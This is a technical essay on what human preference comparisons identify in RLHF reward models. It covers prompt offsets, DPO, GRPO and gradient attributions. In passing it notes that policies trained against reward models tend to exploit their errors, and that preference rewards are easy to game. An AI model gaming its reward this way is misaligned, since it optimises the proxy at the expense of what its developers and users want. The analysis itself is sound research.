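# What preference data determine in a learned reward model, and what they leave open

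## Reward models, preference comparisons and what it means to identify a quantity

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the response's score. Developers train reward models on human comparisons of responses, then use the scores to steer a language model towards responses that people like. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

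Researchers collect comparisons for convenience. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. For qualities such as tone or politeness, there is rarely one correct answer that an annotator could write down. Annotators therefore choose between answers, and a network learns numerical scores from their choices.

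Those numbers, which look like measurements, are inferred from training data that contain only choices between responses to the same prompt. Many different scoring functions account for the same choices equally well. Some statements about a learned reward hold in every scoring function that fits the data, while others hold only in the one that a particular training run happened to produce. Anyone who treats a reward model as evidence about what people want has to be able to tell these two kinds of statement apart.

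### From a language model to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or word pieces) and computes a long list of numbers, a hidden state, at each token. Its last layer normally turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers remove that layer and attach a linear head, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the notation of Liu and colleagues,

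r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response, φ(x, y) the hidden state and η the weights. For the language model LLaMA 7B, φ has 4,096 entries. The head usually takes the hidden state at the last token, according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last position can draw on the whole prompt and the whole response.

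In one training example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The user preferred the longer answer. For training, the example consists of the prompt, the two responses and which one the user preferred. It leaves out how strongly the user preferred that response and whether it was any good.

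To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score, the probability that an annotator prefers y1 to y2 becomes

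P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the network scores the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r, and the loss is

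−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. If the chosen response scores 1.5 higher, the loss is 0.20. If it scores 1.5 lower, the loss is 1.70, and the update raises its score relative to the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is exactly what it is.

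In common variations, the loss still depends on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt. Llama 2's loss subtracts a margin from the difference in reward, so that a strongly preferred response must outscore the other by more. Llama 3's loss omits the margin because its benefit shrank with scale.

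### Where developers use the scores

The best-known use is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left unchecked, this process tends to find responses that exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, the language model from which this stage of training began. The policy π is trained to maximise

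E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is KL-regularised training.

A simpler use involves no reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In rejection sampling, the developer then fine-tunes the language model on the responses that the reward model ranked highly.

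RLHF is now one stage among several. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon, in which most stages come before any preference reward. Training on mathematics and coding comes early because a program can check the answers. RLHF comes last, using an openly released reward model, because a preference reward is the easiest to game and the developers wanted to limit the time spent optimising it. This last stage raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

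Some developers have replaced the scoring network with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it judges. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, cites several studies in which such judges generalised better than Bradley–Terry models, but Lambert writes that they tend to trail conventional reward models on benchmarks designed for reward models. Some developers use these judges to compare responses with a reference. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the judge compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the developers convert its confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) likewise describes comparing every response with one from a fixed outside model. The resulting reward is relative to the reference response. The conventional network r(x, y) scores a response without comparing it with another, which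 makes the score harder to interpret.

### Two models, one set of predictions

Suppose prompt 1 has responses A and B, and prompt 2 has responses C and D. Two reward models score the four responses as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A (prompt 1) | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Score of B (prompt 1) | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| Score of C (prompt 2) | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Score of D (prompt 2) | 0.1 | 1.1 |
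| Probability that A beats B | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Probability that C beats D | 0.574 | 0.574 |

Model 2's scores are Model 1's scores minus 2 for prompt 1 and plus 1 for prompt 2. A prompt offset is an amount added equally to every score for a given prompt. It cancels when one score is subtracted from another for the same prompt, so in both models A scores 1.5 higher than B, and C scores 0.3 higher than D. The two models therefore have the same loss on any number of comparisons between A and B and between C and D.

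The two models differ in almost every other respect. Model 1 ranks A highest of the four responses, while Model 2 ranks it third. The average score for prompt 1 is 0.45 in Model 1 and −1.55 in Model 2. A developer who kept every response scoring above 0.5 would keep only A under Model 1, and C and D under Model 2.

### What it means to identify a quantity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to describe this situation. They treat a data source as a function S that takes a reward function r and returns the data r would generate if collection never stopped. For preference comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, S(r) consists of the probabilities σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)) for every prompt x and every pair of responses y1 and y2.

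We can sort all possible reward functions into groups, placing r and r′ together whenever S(r) = S(r′). Skalse and colleagues call this sorting the invariance partition of S. Two reward functions in the same group are observationally equivalent, which means they predict the same data and no further data from that source can separate them. Model 1 and Model 2 are observationally equivalent. A learning algorithm that fits the data perfectly will find a reward function in the right group, but the data cannot determine which one.

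A quantity is anything one can compute from a reward function, such as the score of A, the gap between A and B, or the best response to prompt 1. Call it g. The quantity is identified if it has the same value throughout each group, that is, if

S(r) = S(r′) implies g(r) = g(r′).

The score of A fails this test because it is 1.2 in one model and −0.8 in an observationally equivalent one. The ranking of A against C also fails. The gap between A and B passes, because a probability of 0.818 corresponds only to a difference of 1.5. The best response to prompt 1 also passes, because it depends only on that gap. Skalse and colleagues stress cases like this last one, where ambiguity in the reward does no harm because the task's result is the same across the whole group.

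What can be identified depends on the source of data and on the assumptions built into S. If annotators also compared responses across prompts, the groups would be smaller. If S recorded only which response people usually prefer, and not how often, the groups would be larger, and doubling every score would leave the recorded preferences unchanged. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, doubling the scores in Model 1 would raise the predicted probability that people prefer A to B from 0.818 to 0.953. The scale of the rewards is therefore identified, but only because of what the formula assumes about inconsistency in people's choices.

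Identification also assumes unlimited data. Suppose 1,000 annotators compared A with B and 818 chose A. The estimated difference in score would be 1.5, with a standard error of about 0.08, and more annotators would shrink the error. Real datasets seldom compare one pair that often, so estimates of identified quantities can be poor. The score of A alone is not identified, so no number of annotators would determine it.

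### The network and the data behind it

Facts about a trained network are easy to confuse with facts about the preferences it was trained on. Model 1 gives A a score of 1.2, which anyone with the weights can check by running the network. The score matters in practice if a developer applies a cutoff. But it describes Model 1 and is no evidence that people think well of A, since Model 2 fits their choices equally well with a score of −0.8 for A.

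Such a number can come from the linear head. In Lambert's example code, the head includes a bias, a constant added to every score. The bias cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the gradient of the comparison loss with respect to it is zero. The comparison loss therefore does not move the bias from its initial value, although the bias is part of every score the network returns.

Lambert describes the output for a single text as the relative likelihood that the text is chosen. The word "relative" matters because a probability of being chosen requires a second response. Applying σ to the score of A alone gives 0.77 in Model 1 and 0.31 in Model 2, but neither figure is the probability of any choice that an annotator faced.

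The network can also fail to match the data even where the scores are not in doubt. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe what the comparisons contain without assuming a Bradley–Terry model. They use the conditional preference distribution, which gives the probability that one response beats the other for each prompt and each pair of responses that the data compare. This distribution exists whether or not any set of scores can reproduce it. Training on the Bradley–Terry loss finds the scores whose predictions come closest to it, measured by KL divergence averaged over the pairs in the data.

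Even the best-fitting scores may describe people's preferences badly. Suppose people compare three responses to one prompt, E, F and G, and prefer E to F, F to G and G to E, each with probability 0.7. No scores can produce this pattern, because E would have to score above F, F above G, and G above E. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even chance for every comparison. The network then computes a difference of zero between E and F, which is accurate as a description of the network but not of people's preferences. How often real preference data depart this far from the model is an empirical question, which the definition of identification cannot settle because it assumes the model holds. Skalse and colleagues list this among the limits of their results.

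A network also returns scores for responses that nobody has compared. *ResponseRank* (2025) contrasts RLHF with classical ranking problems, where analysts estimate one strength for each item in a fixed set. In RLHF, nearly every prompt-response pair is unique, and training estimates the parameters of a function that scores them all. Its score for a new response depends on the network's architecture and training as well as the comparisons.

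Quantities other than scores need the same care. A gradient attribution, for example, measures a token's importance by the derivative of the score with respect to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token in the network. If the derivative is large, a small change in the embedding would change the score a lot.

One can compute definite gradient attributions from the weights of any trained reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, make the stronger claim that these attributions are identified. Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. It reconstructs a reward by contrasting a language model's responses after RLHF with its responses before. They show that this determines the reward only up to an offset for each prompt, and conclude that reward differences and gradient attributions are unique but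 the overall level of the rewards is not. Yet one of their methods for repairing a language model accepts a response only if its adjusted reward is at least zero, and that cutoff depends on the overall level.

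## Why differences between responses are fixed and absolute levels are not

On the standard view, preference data determine the difference between the scores a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt, but not the absolute level of those scores. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude from this that one must either fix the level by convention or interpret a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies. The case for the standard view is strong, because a short proof shows that comparisons leave only the level undetermined, and the usual ways of training a language model on a reward do not require it.

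### The proof in both directions

One direction follows from the cancellation in the four-response example. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x), the offset f(x) cancels from every difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so both functions predict the same choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves the same for rankings of several responses. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, in which an annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to e raised to the response's score. The offset multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by e^f(x), which cancels.

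The converse rules out any subtler change to the scores that would also leave every probability alone. The logistic function has an inverse, the log-odds, so each probability corresponds to exactly one reward difference:

log [P / (1 − P)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2), where P is the probability that an annotator prefers y1 to y2.

If r and r′ agree on every probability, they therefore agree on every difference. Choose one response y0 for each prompt and define f(x) = r′(x, y0) − r(x, y0). For any other response y to that prompt,

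r′(x, y) − r′(x, y0) = r(x, y) − r(x, y0), and so r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x).

The two functions differ only by a prompt offset. In the four-response example, people prefer A to B with probability 0.818, and log(0.818/0.182) is 1.5, which is the gap between their scores in both models. *PITA* (2025), which describes a method for steering a language model while it generates text, uses the inverse to express the score of any response to a prompt as the score of one reference response plus the log-odds that the response is preferred to the reference.

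Preference data fix the reward differences between responses only if enough comparisons link the responses. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences. If the responses to one prompt fall into two groups that nobody compares with each other, a different constant can be added to the rewards in each group without changing how well the model fits the data.

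In a network with a linear head, comparisons can leave some weights undetermined as well as the bias. Suppose one entry of the hidden state recorded only whether the prompt was about medicine. It would have the same value for both responses in a comparison, so the comparisons would carry no information about its weight. That weight would still raise or lower the score of every response to a medical prompt.

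Each prompt has its own offset because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Skalse and colleagues study a more general setting in which people may also compare behaviours with different starting points. In that setting, logistic comparisons of complete behaviours determine total reward up to a single constant shared by all starting points. If people also compare fragments of behaviour, including an empty fragment whose reward is zero by definition, that constant is fixed too. Ordinary preference data contain nothing that fixes the offsets. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, conclude that one should not compare scores across prompts, because a suitable offset can reverse the result of any such comparison.

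### The same ambiguity in a reward inferred from behaviour

The contrastive method in *IR³* starts from different data. Beigi and colleagues have no human choices to work with, only responses sampled from a language model before and after RLHF. They assume that the trained policy π_E is related to the baseline π_0 by

π_E(y | x) = π_0(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here R is the reward to be recovered, and the partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_0(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)) over all possible responses. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cannot be computed directly because there are too many possible responses.

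The method avoids the problem by turning reward recovery into a guessing game. For each prompt it gathers one response from π_E and K responses from π_0, and trains a network to pick out the one from π_E. If candidate i is that response, the probability of drawing the whole set is

π_E(y_i | x) · ∏_{j≠i} π_0(y_j | x) = exp(R(x, y_i)) · [∏_k π_0(y_k | x) / Z(x)].

The factor in square brackets is the same whichever candidate came from π_E. Each candidate is equally likely in advance, so Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability for candidate i as this expression divided by its sum over all the candidates. The bracket cancels, and with it the partition function and every baseline probability:

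P(candidate i came from π_E) = exp(R(x, y_i)) / Σ_j exp(R(x, y_j)).

With a single baseline response (K = 1), this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the same argument applies in both directions. Adding f(x) to R multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by e^f(x), which cancels and leaves the posteriors unchanged. Conversely, the logarithm of the ratio between two candidates' posteriors equals their difference in reward, so the posteriors determine these differences. Corollary A.2 of *IR³* accordingly states that R and R′ are observationally equivalent if and only if R′(x, y) = R(x, y) + f(x). The corollary also makes a claim about gradients, which needs a separate assumption.

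The game recovers the reward divided by the penalty strength β. Beigi and colleagues give the exponent as R/β when they first state the relation between the two policies, but their theorem omits β. A reward difference of 1.5 with β = 0.5 and one of 0.3 with β = 0.1 both appear as 3, and someone who sees only the responses cannot tell them apart. The network learns the logarithm of π_E/π_0, up to an offset, whatever process produced the two policies. This matches the reward used in training, up to this scaling and offset, only if training reached the optimum of its objective.

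### What the reconstruction tests measured

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on five publicly known reward models, comparing each with the reward recovered from the behaviour it had shaped. The baseline was a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. By default they used 50,000 contrastive pairs with K = 4, and they repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

The Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings that two sets of scores produce, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, with a reported average of 0.865. The recovered and original rewards agreed on which of two responses was better in 83.8% to 87.8% of cases, with a reported average of 85.8%. (The five rows average 0.862 and 86.1%, a trivial discrepancy. The introduction's claim of a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration is a larger one, since only the best of the five reached it.)

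What these numbers mean depends on whether the correlations pool responses to different prompts. The paper does not state this, but they probably do, because it calls them "global correlations" and also reports how far the two rewards agree on the top 10% of responses. With only a handful of responses per prompt, a top 10% makes sense only across prompts.

A correlation pooled across prompts partly measures each prompt's offset, which the training objective does not determine. In the four-response example, Models 1 and 2 agree perfectly within each prompt, but across all four responses their Spearman correlation is 0.4 and their Pearson correlation, which uses the scores rather than their ranks, is 0.18.

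Pooling scores across prompts can also make a reconstruction look more accurate than it is. If both networks give high scores to every answer to an easy question, their pooled correlation will be high even if they score different answers highest. For a rough estimate, suppose both networks have the same variance W within prompts and the same variance B between prompts, recover the differences perfectly, and have unrelated offsets. Their pooled correlation is then W/(W + B), so the reported average Pearson correlation of 0.885 would require offsets to account for at most 11.5% of the variance in scores. Either offsets were small in these tests, or the networks had similar offsets for reasons other than the objective, such as similar pretraining.

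Offsets might also explain why the results stopped improving. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and stayed at 0.89 with 100,000. Enlarging the reward network beyond 98 million parameters did not help either. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to the limited information in the contrast between the two policies, but free offsets would also limit a correlation pooled across prompts. Averaging correlations computed separately for each prompt would show whether offsets are the cause.

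The pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret if the two responses in each pair share a prompt, because offsets cannot affect it. But it tests only the sign of each difference, and a model with 86% accuracy still orders about one pair in seven incorrectly.

In a second test, Beigi and colleagues checked whether the recovered reward could replace the original in training. They used it to train a new policy from the same baseline with the same settings, then had GPT-4 compare the new policy's responses with those of the original trained policy. The new policy won 45.8% to 49.2% of the comparisons across the five reward models, where 50% would mean that GPT-4 favored neither policy. A result this close to 50% was not automatic, since in a comparison of methods the untrained baseline won 18.2% and a policy that simply imitated the trained model's responses won 38.5%.

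The KL divergence figures are weaker evidence of a minimal shift than the paper suggests. The divergence between the retrained and original policies was 0.021 to 0.034, but the untrained baseline's was only 0.046, so retraining closed at most about half of a small gap. The win rates are better evidence, and they are also the right test, because a retrained policy can match the original even if the recovered reward doesn't have the original's offsets.

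### Why the optimal policy does not depend on the level

The last point follows from the solution to KL-regularised training. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ_y π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

Define a candidate solution and its partition function by

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for r turns the objective into

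β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both Z(x) and every numerator in π* by exp(f(x)/β), so the optimal policy does not change. For example, if A and B are the only responses to prompt 1, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.5, then Model 1 and Model 2 both lead to a policy that answers A with probability 0.953.

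The reward's scale matters here, but only relative to β. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that multiplying the reward and β by the same constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Doubling the scores in Model 1 without changing β would raise the probability of A to 0.998.

The optimal value of the objective depends on the level of the rewards, although the optimal policy does not. This value equals β log Z(x), which is 0.88 for prompt 1 under Model 1 and −1.12 under Model 2. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding an offset to the rewards changes the optimal value by the offset's average over prompts. This was a problem for value-incentivised preference optimisation, which includes the optimal value in the objective for learning the reward. The learner could shift the scores to change that value by any amount and still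 fit the preferences equally well, so the method restricts the reward functions to a class that rules out such shifts.

### How DPO picks one reward from each class

Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on these facts. DPO trains a language model on human comparisons without first training a separate reward model. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone. They then show in two lemmas that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and have the same optimal policy under KL-regularised training, so any reward function in the class can be used to train the policy.

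Their main theorem says that every class contains a reward of the form

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

for some language model π, as long as the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. The proof takes any reward in the class and subtracts β log Z(x). That quantity depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and by the rearranged formula for π* it has the required form.

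Only one such member exists. Suppose two rewards of this form, built from language models π and π′, differed by f(x). Then π′(y | x) would equal π(y | x) · exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sets of probabilities must add up to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0. In effect, DPO selects the reward for which the best achievable value of the training objective is zero on every prompt. Putting this form into the Bradley–Terry loss lets developers train π directly on comparisons.

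With the same reference probabilities and β as before, Model 1 and Model 2 both reduce to scores of 0.32 for A and −1.18 for B. These scores are unique, but the preferences do not determine their level. If β were 1 instead of 0.5, the DPO scores would be 0.49 for A and −1.01 for B, with the gap still 1.5. Under other conventions, centring the scores for each prompt on zero gives A a score of 0.75, and setting B's score to zero gives A a score of 1.5.

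DPO's performance supports the claim that a policy can be trained without an independently learned level. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, in experiments with language models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

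### What selection and training do with offset and scale

In the simplest case, best-of-n sampling, the choice depends only on the order of the scores within a prompt. Adding f(x) to every score for the prompt, or multiplying them all by a positive number, therefore leaves the choice unchanged. The size of the differences doesn't matter either. If the candidates answer different prompts, however, the offsets f(x) can affect which one is chosen.

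Reinforcement learning takes many small steps, and an offset can affect the steps without affecting their destination. In a basic policy-gradient method, the language model samples a response and the update is r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x), where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. An offset adds f(x) · ∇log π(y | x) to the update. On average this extra term is zero:

Σ_y π(y | x) · f(x) · ∇log π(y | x) = f(x) · ∇Σ_y π(y | x) = f(x) · ∇1 = 0.

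An update from a single sample can still move the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose a policy with one parameter currently answers A or B with equal probability, and raising the parameter makes A more likely. The gradient of log π is then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Under Model 1, sampling A gives an update of 0.6 and sampling B gives 0.15. Under Model 2, the updates are −0.4 and 1.15. The average update is 0.375 under both models, but under Model 2, sampling A, the better response, makes the policy less likely to produce it again.

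Subtracting a baseline corrects this. If the baseline is the average score for the prompt, both updates become 0.375 in both models. Wu and colleagues show algebraically that the gradient with this baseline can be written entirely in terms of reward differences:

Σ_{y1, y2} (r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)) · π(y2 | x) · ∇π(y1 | x).

PPO learns its baseline with a second network called a value function. If two runs start with the same value function but their rewards differ by an offset, their first updates differ, and the runs can match only after the value function has learned the offset. Wu and colleagues prove that DPO is invariant to offsets and that PPO, for this reason, is not. Rafailov and colleagues also link the level of the reward to unstable training, because the gradient can have high variance without a good baseline.

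Wu and colleagues proposed P3O, an alternative to PPO that samples two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference in their rewards. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses over PPO's 57.0% of the time. P3O also updates on whole responses instead of single tokens, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from removing offsets.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with the value function. For each prompt the policy samples a group of responses (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), and the reward model scores them. Each response then receives the advantage

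(r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

which determines how strongly the update favours or discourages it. *DeepSeekMath* presents this as a good match for reward models, because they too learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Subtracting the mean does remove the offset exactly, in every group and from the first step. Dividing by the standard deviation goes further and removes each prompt's scale.

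The table shows these procedures applied to the four-response example, with β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives equal probability to both responses to each prompt. For the centred scores and GRPO advantages, each group consists of the two responses to one prompt.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1 with all scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 choices | A and C | A and C | A and C |
| Optimal probability of A | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
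| Optimal probability of C | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.769 |
| Score of A minus group mean | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Score of C minus group mean | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GRPO advantage of A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO advantage of C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal value of the objective, prompt 1 | 0.88 | −1.12 | 2.05 |

GRPO gives A and C the same advantage, although people prefer A to B with probability 0.818 and C to D with probability 0.574. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the data determine that the first gap in reward is five times the second. GRPO discards this information along with the offset. Dividing a group's scores by their standard deviation s also changes the balance between reward and penalty. With the penalty coefficient at β, it moves the policy in the same direction as leaving the scores undivided and setting the coefficient to βs. At the start of training, s is 0.75 for prompt 1 and 0.15 for prompt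 2, so the penalty is in effect five times weaker on prompt 2 than on prompt 1.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise the division for a related reason. They studied maths problems whose answers a program marks right or wrong. If nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives the question extra weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives this weight as 1/√(p(1 − p)) for a question with success rate p. The weight is 2 when half the answers are right and about 10 when 1% are.

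As a remedy, Liu, Chen and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean and omits the division. An older method, RLOO, subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that for a group of J responses the two methods differ only by the constant factor J/(J − 1). For a reward model trained on comparisons, both remove the absolute level of the scores, which the data leave open, and keep the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The data determine those sizes if the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes how inconsistency in people's choices reflects differences in reward. A developer who doubts that assumption has less reason to preserve them, and may accept the division as a way to stop a few prompts with widely spread scores from dominating training.

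## Why gradients with respect to the response survive and gradients with respect to the prompt do not

Comparisons leave the score of a response open, but Beigi and colleagues state that they still identify gradient attributions, which measure how much each token matters to that score. They argue, in a bracketed remark at the end of the proof of Corollary A.2, that the offset f(x) does not depend on the response, so its derivative with respect to the response is zero. They do not test the claim, and the attributions in their experiments come from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an internal activation as a sum of a few learned features), not from gradients.

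The remark holds for response tokens, given an assumption about the embedding space, but not for prompt tokens. A single backward pass through a reward model returns gradients for both, so an analyst can easily plot them on one heatmap as if the preference data determined both.

### Differentiating the response and the prompt

Write p for the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and e for those of the response's tokens, so that the network computes r(p, e). As the previous section showed, any reward function that fits the comparisons equally well has the form

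r′(p, e) = r(p, e) + f(p).

Now hold the prompt fixed and differentiate with respect to e_t, the embedding of token t in the response:

∂r′/∂e_t = ∂r/∂e_t + ∂f/∂e_t = ∂r/∂e_t.

The offset drops out because e_t does not appear in f(p). For the embedding p_i of a prompt token, it stays:

∂r′/∂p_i = ∂r/∂p_i + ∂f/∂p_i.

Since f can be any smooth function of the prompt, the last term can be any vector. The prompt gradient of a score can therefore point in any direction without changing any predicted choice.

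A derivative is a limit of difference quotients, so the response gradient depends only on differences between r(p, e) and the scores of slightly altered responses to the same prompt. Preference data determine these differences. The prompt gradient depends on how the score of the same response changes when the prompt changes slightly, which the data don't determine because annotators never compare responses across prompts.

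An analyst can still get an identified prompt gradient by differentiating a reward difference instead of a score. For two responses e and e*, the offset cancels before the differentiation begins:

∂/∂p_i [r′(p, e) − r′(p, e*)] = ∂/∂p_i [r(p, e) − r(p, e*)].

The gradient of the difference between two responses' scores with respect to the prompt measures how a prompt token affects that difference, which can be quite different from the token's effect on either score.

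A toy reward function takes one prompt token and two response tokens, each embedded as a single number. The reward is r = p·a + a·b, where p is the prompt embedding and a and b are the response embeddings. With p = 1, response 1 (a = 1, b = 2) scores 3 and response 2 (a = 2, b = −1) scores 0. A second reward function subtracts 4p from every score, which gives −1 and −4. The reward difference is 3 under both functions, so under both, people prefer response 1 with probability 0.95.

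For response 1, the derivatives with respect to a and b are 3 and 1 under both functions. The derivative with respect to p is 1 under the first function and −3 under the second, so whether the prompt token appears to raise or lower the score depends on which function is used. The derivative of the reward difference with respect to p is −1 under both. In the first function, increasing p raises both scores but raises response 2's faster, so response 1's lead shrinks.

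The derivation applies to embeddings but not to deeper activations, because the hidden state at a response token already contains information about the prompt, and an offset can pass through it. In the earlier example of a hidden-state entry that records only whether the prompt is about medicine, the gradient with respect to that entry is the weight that preference data do not determine.

### The same algebra in image classifiers

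Researchers who interpret image classifiers found this ambiguity earlier and drew a more pessimistic conclusion. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) observed that adding the same function g(x) of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇g(x) to each logit's gradient. They concluded that logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own, although much work on saliency maps relies on them.

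The same algebra applies to reward models if we treat the prompt as the image and each candidate response as a class. The reward r(x, y) is then the logit of class y, and with two candidates the softmax is the Bradley–Terry formula. In a classifier, a class is only an index, so we can differentiate the logit only with respect to the image, which the offset depends on. A response has its own embeddings, so we can also differentiate the reward with respect to the response. The offset does not change these gradients because it depends only on the prompt.

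*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) gives a working example in which the image classifier VGG19 is changed by adding to every logit ten times the summed activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer. The probabilities did not change. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, moved to the top-left corner when computed from logits, whether the picture showed a soccer ball or a dog. They stayed in place when computed from probabilities. Further training would not remove the added term because the loss has zero gradient with respect to it, just as the comparison loss has zero gradient with respect to the bias in a reward model's linear head.

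Lerma and Lucas distorted their classifier on purpose, but in ordinary classifiers, logit gradients tend to highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why, since nothing in the loss requires this, and proposed that the logits also act as an implicit model of what images of each class look like. In their experiments, the gradients became more structured and explanatory when training brought this implicit model closer to the real images, and less so when training moved it away. By analogy, a prompt heatmap from a reward model could highlight sensible words and still carry no information about people's preferences.

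Preference data determine the gradients of probabilities because probabilities depend only on differences between logits. For two responses with reward difference Δ, the gradient of σ(Δ) is the gradient of Δ multiplied by σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), so the two gradients point in the same direction.

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) used differences for another reason, to explain why a language model predicts one word instead of another, such as "barking" instead of "crying" after "Can you stop the dog from". They took the gradient of the difference between the two words' outputs, and tested this method on sentences where a known earlier word determines the correct form of a later one. These contrastive explanations identified the earlier word better overall than explanations of a single output, which did not always beat random scores.

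*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach to study how language models rate patients' risk. It attributes the log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW" to the tokens of the prompt, so any amount shared by all the logits cancels. With a reward model, an analyst would compare two responses instead of the two words.

### Gradient times input and shares of a total

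A gradient with respect to an embedding is a vector, and attribution methods differ in how they turn it into one number per token. The gradient-times-input method takes the dot product e_t · ∂r/∂e_t. For a response token, offsets change neither the embedding nor the gradient. In the toy example, a gets 3 and b gets 2 under both reward functions, while the prompt token gets 1 under the first and −3 under the second.

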